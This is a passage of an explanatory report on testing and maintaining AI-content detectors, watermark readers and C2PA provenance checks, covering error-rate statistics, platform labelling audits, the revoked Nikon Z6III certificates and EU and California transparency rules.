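Fifteen authentic images are too few to rank the tools by false positive rate. At 95% confidence, a detector that makes no errors on 15 images could still have a rate of up to 18%, and ScamAI, which made six errors, could have a rate anywhere from about 16% to 68%. The results do cast doubt on ScamAI's advertised accuracy of 95.3%. If it wrongly flagged only 4.7% of images like these, six or more errors in 15 would occur in fewer than one test in 20,000. The advertised figure may come from easier material, or from a mix of content that hides a high error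 rate on news photographs.

The makers' replies support the first explanation. ScamAI's co-founder said that detectors generally need high resolution to recognise a real image. ZeroGPT's chief executive said that resizing, compression, unusual lighting, high contrast and blur can all cause false positives, and that pictures from conflict zones often have several of these qualities. AI or Not's chief executive also mentioned low image quality. News pictures often reach the public in this condition, so a newsroom should treat the problem as a normal limit of the product.

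Sightengine wrongly flagged none of the authentic images, but it missed ten of the 15 heavily edited images. Its founder told NewsGuard that the basic model is meant to flag images that are fully generated or heavily edited, and that the company has more advanced models for lighter edits. The test therefore shows how the cheapest version performs, and the versions that platforms pay for may perform differently.

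There is no agreed correct answer for the lightly edited images. ScamAI's co-founder said the company intends to flag a real photograph if it finds an AI filter, and by that standard flagging 14 out of 15 is a good result. But a reader who wants to know whether the event happened could dismiss a picture of a real event because it was flagged. At least one tool disagreed with the others on 35 of the 45 images, partly because the tools define a positive differently.

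Hive had already given a 96.9% probability of AI generation to a video of the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, in a café. Netanyahu had posted the video to counter false claims that an Iranian missile had killed or maimed him. People on X shared Hive's result, and some claimed it proved his death. Comparison with other pictures from the café confirmed that the video was authentic. Blachez and colleagues think a filter or light edit that blurred the background probably caused the result. If so, Hive may have detected real processing, but its label, "likely to be AI-Generated", misled users about what the processing meant. Hive did not answer NewsGuard's questions.

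### Detectors that the law requires

None of these checks measured a tool against a stated requirement, as an audit must. Some generators have had such a requirement since 2 August 2026, when the California AI Transparency Act took effect. It requires AI providers with at least a million users to offer a public detector for their own output. The EU's AI Act introduced related duties the same day and gave providers until 2 December to make their content detectable in some way.

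Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, worked with WITNESS to find and test these detectors. They examined thirteen companies that met California's threshold, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Midjourney and the audio generators ElevenLabs and Suno. Seven did not appear to have a dedicated public detector. Among the other six, only one company's detector identified every test image from that company's generator. The audit consisted of 243 tests.

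The ground truth for those images is more certain than in the Full Fact or NewsGuard cases, because each came from a known generator. The result also includes misses, which matter a great deal for a tool built only to recognise one company's output. But an outsider who sees a miss cannot tell whether the generator failed to embed a mark or the detector failed to read it. The company can find out by checking its generation records and running the detector internally.

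### Whether platforms keep and show the labels

Most people will never upload a picture to a detector, so they depend on the platform to read the provenance data and display a label. Auditors can test this whole process by posting AI-made content and checking what label, if any, appears.

Indicator tested whether Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube label AI content. In October 2025 it published 516 posts containing AI images and videos across the platforms. It found that they correctly labelled 169, or 33%. In March 2026 it repeated the test with more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest did best, each labelling 67% of the AI content. YouTube labelled about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images.

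The March results depended heavily on which company's model had made the content. IPTC, a standards body for the news media, points out that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything from OpenAI's models. Instagram, which Meta owns, recognised some images from Meta AI that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. Meta AI marks its images with a metadata field that IPTC defines. WITNESS had warned NIST about this kind of failure between companies. A platform's overall percentage therefore depends partly on the mix of generators in the test.

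The metadata that labels rely on can be lost before a file reaches a platform. Mantzarlis (2025), in *The Indicator Guide to AI labels*, found that saving an AI-generated video to a laptop before uploading it elsewhere removed the metadata that many services use. Cropping also defeated the labels. Platforms can also discard the metadata themselves. The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm from AI, records a *Washington Post* test in which reporters uploaded an AI-made video with Content Credentials. No platform they tested kept the credentials or let users see them. Only YouTube gave any notice, and it put the words "Altered or synthetic content" in the video's description, where viewers had to click to find them.

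These audits measure the success rate for the posts in the sample, but not how often platforms put an AI label on authentic photographs. The posts also came from users who were not trying to hide anything.

### Access for large samples

Measuring SynthID's false positive rate would take an auditor far more queries than a journalist makes. Rijo reports that DeepMind researchers tested a version of the image watermark meant for outside partners. The detector caught 99.72% of marked images under the most damaging alterations they tried, at a false positive rate of 0.1%. To show with 95% confidence that the public service's rate is below 0.1%, an auditor would have to submit about 3,000 unmarked images and get no false positives. Google limits each Gemini user to about ten image checks in any 24 hours, according to its help page. At that rate, one person would need about 300 days, and Google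 might update the detector several times before the test ended.

According to Rijo, the SynthID Detector website has daily limits, and its terms ban bulk checking by software. Google's general terms of service are narrower, prohibiting automated access to content only when it violates machine-readable instructions on a web page, such as a robots.txt file that tells programs which pages to avoid. They also prohibit users from misrepresenting who they are to break the rules, which would probably rule out using false accounts. Under the ban Rijo describes, an outside auditor could still check a few disputed files by hand but would need Google's permission to run a script over several thousand.

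Google has a good reason to restrict queries, because someone with unlimited access could alter a marked image a little at a time until the detector no longer found the mark. The EBU, an alliance of public broadcasters, warns in a guide for newsrooms that people have already built tools they claim can remove SynthID watermarks. But the risk is much smaller if Google gives access to a few vetted auditors under contract.

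Even with permission to run large samples, an auditor could not measure errors in ordinary use without a random selection of the files people submit, the answers they received and some way to establish where the files came from. Rijo reports that the Detector deletes uploads after returning a result and keeps a digital fingerprint of each for 24 hours. This protects users' privacy, but an auditor investigating a disputed answer a week later might have little to examine unless the user had saved the file and the result.

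In May 2026 Google was previewing a Content Detection API, which lets other companies' software use its detection service to check larger numbers of files, according to InfoQ's *Google Expands SynthID Adoption for AI Watermarking, Previews Content Detection API* (2026). The first users included Shutterstock, Snap and Canva. Google chose them to help refine the product rather than to publish its error rates.

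## Keeping tools reliable after release

A tool can lose accuracy even if its maker never changes it. New generators produce material unlike a detector's training data, companies replace watermark keys, and the certificates behind signed metadata expire. NIST asked about long-term stability in 2023, but most published error rates still come from a single test.

### Detectors and newer generators

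A content-based detector relies on features that generated material had when developers trained the detector and set its threshold. Many text detectors, for example, look for unusually predictable wording. If a new language model writes less predictably, its texts score closer to human ones and more of them fall below the threshold.

The false positive rate may not change, which makes the decline hard to notice. In the earlier example, AI wrote 50 of 1,000 essays, and the detector caught 80% of those with a 1% false positive rate. If a new model cut the catch rate to 20%, the detector would correctly flag ten essays instead of 40 and would still wrongly flag nine or ten human-written ones. About half the accused students would be innocent, up from one in five. The university would see fewer flags and might conclude that cheating had declined.

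Changing the settings on an old generator can have a similar effect. *LLM Detectors Still Fall Short of Real World* (2024), a test on short news-like posts, found that detectors could fail when the researchers raised two settings that control randomness and repetition, probably because the text became more varied than the detectors were designed to handle.

EvoBench, a benchmark published at the ACL computational linguistics conference in 2025, tests text detectors on successive versions of the same models. It covers 29 versions from seven model families, including ordinary updates and variants that developers fine-tuned or pruned (made smaller by removing parts). All 14 detection methods tested had trouble maintaining their performance across versions.

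Later researchers have reused EvoBench, but its models are getting old. *WaveDetect* (June 2026), which proposes a new text detector, uses the benchmark's news, fiction and biomedical texts to test how well the detector handles updates to commercial models. The newest dated version the paper lists is a GPT-4o release from November 2024, about a year and a half before the paper. The paper also lists "chatgpt-4o-latest", a label that OpenAI moved from one version to the next, so the name does not identify which model produced the text. A good score on this material shows that a detector can handle past updates, but it is little evidence of how the detector would perform on models released in 2026.

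Image detectors also show large drops in performance, but the cause is less clear. Visual detectors did worse on WildAIGC-Bench than on older benchmarks, which differed from it in subjects, editing and compression as well as in generators. To measure ageing alone, a researcher would have to run the same detector every few months on new generators' output, keeping the subjects and file quality the same.

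OpenAI released a free classifier for AI-written text in January 2023 and withdrew it on 20 July, citing its low accuracy. This well-known withdrawal is a poor example of a tool getting worse after release, because the classifier's accuracy was low from the start. In OpenAI's own tests at launch, it identified 26% of AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written ones.

### Watermark readers and old keys

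A watermark reader has to match the method the generator uses. If a company changes the method or key in a new model and does not update the reader, the reader will find no mark in the new images. The company also has to keep supporting the old keys, because images made with them are still in circulation.

Each additional key a reader tries increases the risk of a false match. If a reader tries five keys, and each independently produces a false positive on 0.1% of unmarked files, about 0.5% of unmarked files will match at least one key. A shared reader's false positive rate could rise in the same way as more companies join, unless its operator tightens the thresholds, which would probably make the reader miss more marked files. The operator therefore has to test each new partner's images and retest the whole service whenever a partner joins.

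Updating a tool can also change its results for files it has already checked. Google updated its SynthID Detector in October 2026 after Full Fact's investigation. Without a public description of what changed, a newsroom cannot tell which earlier results to recheck.

### Signatures, signers and statements

A signature on metadata can be mathematically valid even if the signer is no longer trusted or the signed statement is false. The mathematical check gives the same result over time as long as the algorithm remains secure, but trust in the signer can change because certificates expire and issuers can revoke them.

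C2PA uses time-stamps to handle certificate expiry. When a program signs a file, it can send a short digital fingerprint of the data to a time-stamping authority, which returns a signed record of the time. A checker then tests whether the certificate was valid at that time instead of today. If there is no usable time-stamp, C2PA's technical specification requires the checker to use the current date and reject the file's provenance record once the certificate has expired. An unaltered photograph without a usable time-stamp could pass in 2026 and fail in 2028. Signers also have to renew their certificates to keep signing new files. In July 2026, the certificate company DigiCert began sending its retail customers renewal emails 30 and seven days before expiry, according to its *Release notes*.

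Revocation is harder to handle. An issuer revokes a certificate when it no longer vouches for it, for instance because someone has stolen the private key. A checker can detect this by reading a status response that the signing program stored in the file or by querying the issuer's server. C2PA makes the online query optional because it can reveal to an observer which file someone is checking. A checker that skips the query has to record that it did so.

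The stored response shows only that the certificate was good around the time of signing. According to C2PA's security guidance, checkers can keep validating records indefinitely, even after the certificate expires or its issuer revokes it. That makes sense if someone steals a key in 2027, because the theft casts no doubt on photographs time-stamped in 2026. But if a camera has had a fault since its first day, all its signatures are equally doubtful.

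### Nikon's revoked certificates

On 27 August 2025, Nikon released firmware for its Z6III camera that added a C2PA signing function. Photographers could request a certificate through Nikon's online service and load it onto the camera. On 4 September, PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) described how to make the camera sign a picture it should have rejected. Nikon regarded the function as a beta version but was already issuing real certificates.

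The photographer Adam Horshack found the fault in the Nikon camera's multiple exposure mode, which combines several raw images into one. The camera accepted a raw image from a camera with no signing function, then signed the result. Nikon confirmed the problem on 4 September and suspended its Authenticity Service. Nikon Rumors' *Nikon temporarily suspended the Nikon Authenticity Service* (2025) reproduced the company's notice the next day.

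In a more serious example, Horshack then used AI to generate a picture of a pug flying an aeroplane, converted it to Nikon's raw format and inserted the data into a file from a second Z6III. Using multiple exposure mode, he got his first camera to sign an exact digital copy of the AI image.

The suspension stopped Nikon from issuing certificates to new users, but existing ones stayed on the cameras. A camera deleted its certificate only when the owner next connected it to Nikon's online service, so an owner who stayed offline could keep signing images. New firmware would not have invalidated images already signed. Horshack argued in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users* that checkers would continue to accept those images unless Nikon revoked the certificates.

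About two weeks after the discovery, Nikon told registered users by email that it would invalidate every certificate it had issued since the launch, and that the credentials on their existing images "cannot be used as proof of provenance". Because Nikon revoked the certificates as a group, genuine photographs, including any by photojournalists, lost their proof of provenance along with the fakes.

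Revocation also had no effect when tools did not check for it. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reported that the available checking tools did not check for revocation by default and still accepted Horshack's images. The images failed when he forced the tools to check. The table applies the three questions to the pug picture.

| Question | How a checker can find out | Answer for the pug picture |
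|---|---|---|
| Is the signature valid? | Compare the file with the signature, using the public key | Yes, before and after revocation |
| Is the signer still trusted? | Check the certificate, the trust list and the revocation status | No, after revocation, but default settings missed this |
| Is the signed statement true? | Look for evidence beyond the signature | No, because AI had generated the picture |

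Horshack asked the developers of c2patool, an open-source checker, to turn on the revocation check by default. More than a year later, in November 2026, the online revocation query was still off by default in the library behind the tool, according to the *Settings reference* of the Content Authenticity Initiative, which promotes Content Credentials and publishes open-source software for them. Even with the query turned on, the library goes online only if the file contains no stored status response, unless a separate setting makes it go online first.

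Nikon told users within weeks what to distrust. But it had still not restored the service by 25 August 2026, almost a year after the suspension, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more, Nikon Imaging Cloud will be enhanced* (2026).

Another camera maker, Sony, has added a check on whether the signed statement is true. According to Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution*, the check can verify that a camera photographed a real three-dimensional subject rather than a flat image on a screen. It works on still images but not video. This should make it harder to pass off a photograph of a monitor as a real scene, but it might not prevent a fault like Nikon's, where the false image entered the camera as data.

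### Trust lists and conformance

A checker also needs a current list of the authorities whose certificates it should accept. C2PA has replaced its interim trust list with an official one and added a list for time-stamping authorities. It froze the interim list on 1 January 2026 and no longer adds certificates to it, but those already on it still count for older files.

According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists*, the coalition's own public checker, the Verify website, was still using the interim list after the freeze. The site would presumably show a picture from a new product that is only on the official list as coming from an unknown signer, which would mislead users even if the camera and the signature were both sound.

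A product must pass C2PA's conformance programme before it can use a certificate under the official list. The programme had a limited launch in June 2025 and, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust*, is now fully running. It covers programs that write Content Credentials, programs that check them, and certificate authorities. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program* explains that applicants sign a legal agreement, supply documents and answer staff questions. Makers of signing products must describe how they create and store keys and protect against abuse.

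Trust Over IP's *The C2PA Conformance Program* (2025), a summary of a talk by Scott Perry, says that applicants in the first phase would declare for themselves that they met the requirements, rather than undergo an independent audit. Auditing was complex, and C2PA wanted to start quickly. Even a checker that conforms to the specification might accept the pug picture, because the specification allows it to skip the online revocation query.

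The algorithms behind the signatures may need replacing as well. The Content Authenticity Initiative's library supports seven signature algorithms, all based on RSA or elliptic curves, and a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break both kinds. If C2PA had to retire an algorithm, it would need to prevent new signatures with it while preserving trust in years of photographs already signed with it. The specification lists deprecated algorithms that checkers still accept, but continuing to accept an algorithm would be unsafe if forgers could break it.

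### A maintenance cycle

These failures suggest a cycle of six steps. Researchers, NIST or legislators have proposed some of them, and the others are inferences from the cases.

| Step | What it is for | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed regression set | Finding out whether an update broke something that worked | Inferred from a c2patool fault |
| Fresh samples | Measuring performance on new generators | Proposed by *DetectRL* and *LLM Detectors Still Fall Short of Real World* |
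| Retest at each update | Tying error rates to a version | Inferred from EvoBench's results |
| Public version log | Identifying results that need another look | Inferred; c2patool already has one |
| Error reports | Finding faults that the tests missed | Recommended by NIST; California requires companies to collect feedback |
| Withdrawal rule | Deciding in advance when to suspend a tool | Inferred from the OpenAI and Nikon cases |

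A regression set is the files that the maker runs through every version of a tool. It should include old files, because a new version can lose the ability to read them. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Changelog* for c2patool records one such case, a September 2025 repair to a version that could no longer read an outdated data field. A fixed set also lets a detector's maker compare versions file by file and see which authentic photographs an update has started to flag. The maker should keep part of the set from the developers, who could otherwise tune the detector to those files.

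A fixed test set has no samples from generators released after it was built, so the maker also needs to collect fresh ones. *DetectRL* (2024) offers a framework for building a benchmark that changes as generators and attacks do. *LLM Detectors Still Fall Short of Real World* likewise favours evolving tests designed for a particular use over large collections generated once. About 400 texts from a new model are enough to measure a catch rate of 80% to within roughly four percentage points. Establishing a very low false positive rate takes tens of thousands of authentic items, so a maker could test for misses after every major model release and for false positives less often.

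Retesting has to be largely automatic when updates are frequent. Between 6 November 2025 and 11 June 2026, c2patool went from version 0.26.0 to 0.26.67, more than two releases a week. Changes outside the tool, such as a new generator or a new edition of the C2PA specification, should also trigger a test. The specification reached version 2.3 in January 2026.

The c2patool log records that in January 2026 developers fixed a check that should have run after signing but did not, so a company that relied on the check knows to re-examine earlier files. But many other entries contain only a version number and a date. A detection service would also need to log changes to its threshold, since these can alter results even when the model stays the same.

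The error reports that NIST recommends collecting are much more useful if they include the file, the exact query, the time and the tool's version. The service could attach these automatically if the user agrees. But reports will be biased towards false accusations, because a student whose AI-written essay passed has no reason to complain.

Vendors should set the limits in a withdrawal rule before anything goes wrong. A vendor could promise to suspend an essay detector if it wrongly flags more than 1% of the human essays in the regression set, or misses more than half the output of a widely used model. The vendor would also need a way to reach people who had relied on earlier results. Nikon could email its registered users, but the operator of a free website without accounts would have no way to contact past users.

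### Who has to do the work

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark their output in a machine-readable way and make it detectable. Their methods must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible". Because the duty is ongoing, a provider whose marks became unreadable after an update would arguably be in breach. But the article sets no maximum error rate or schedule for retesting, and does not expressly require a free public detector.

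A code of practice gives companies practical steps for meeting the transparency duties. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announced the final version on 10 June and described it as voluntary. The Commission says its AI Office will review the code at least every two years and may help update it as technology changes. These reviews keep the guidance current, but someone still has to retest each company's tools far more often.

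California's AI Transparency Act is more specific about detectors. Covered providers must offer a free tool that detects their own image, video and audio output. The tool must have a programming interface so that people can use it without visiting the provider's website. This could help auditors who need large samples, although providers may impose reasonable limits to protect their systems. Providers must collect feedback on how well the tool works and use relevant feedback in any attempt to improve it. The Act does not require them to try to improve the tool, publish error rates or retest on a schedule.

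Neither Article 50 nor the California Act imposes these duties on a company that only sells detectors for other companies' output. California's requirement for a free detection tool also does not cover text. A university that buys an essay detector would have to write retests, notice of new versions and a withdrawal rule into its contract with the vendor.
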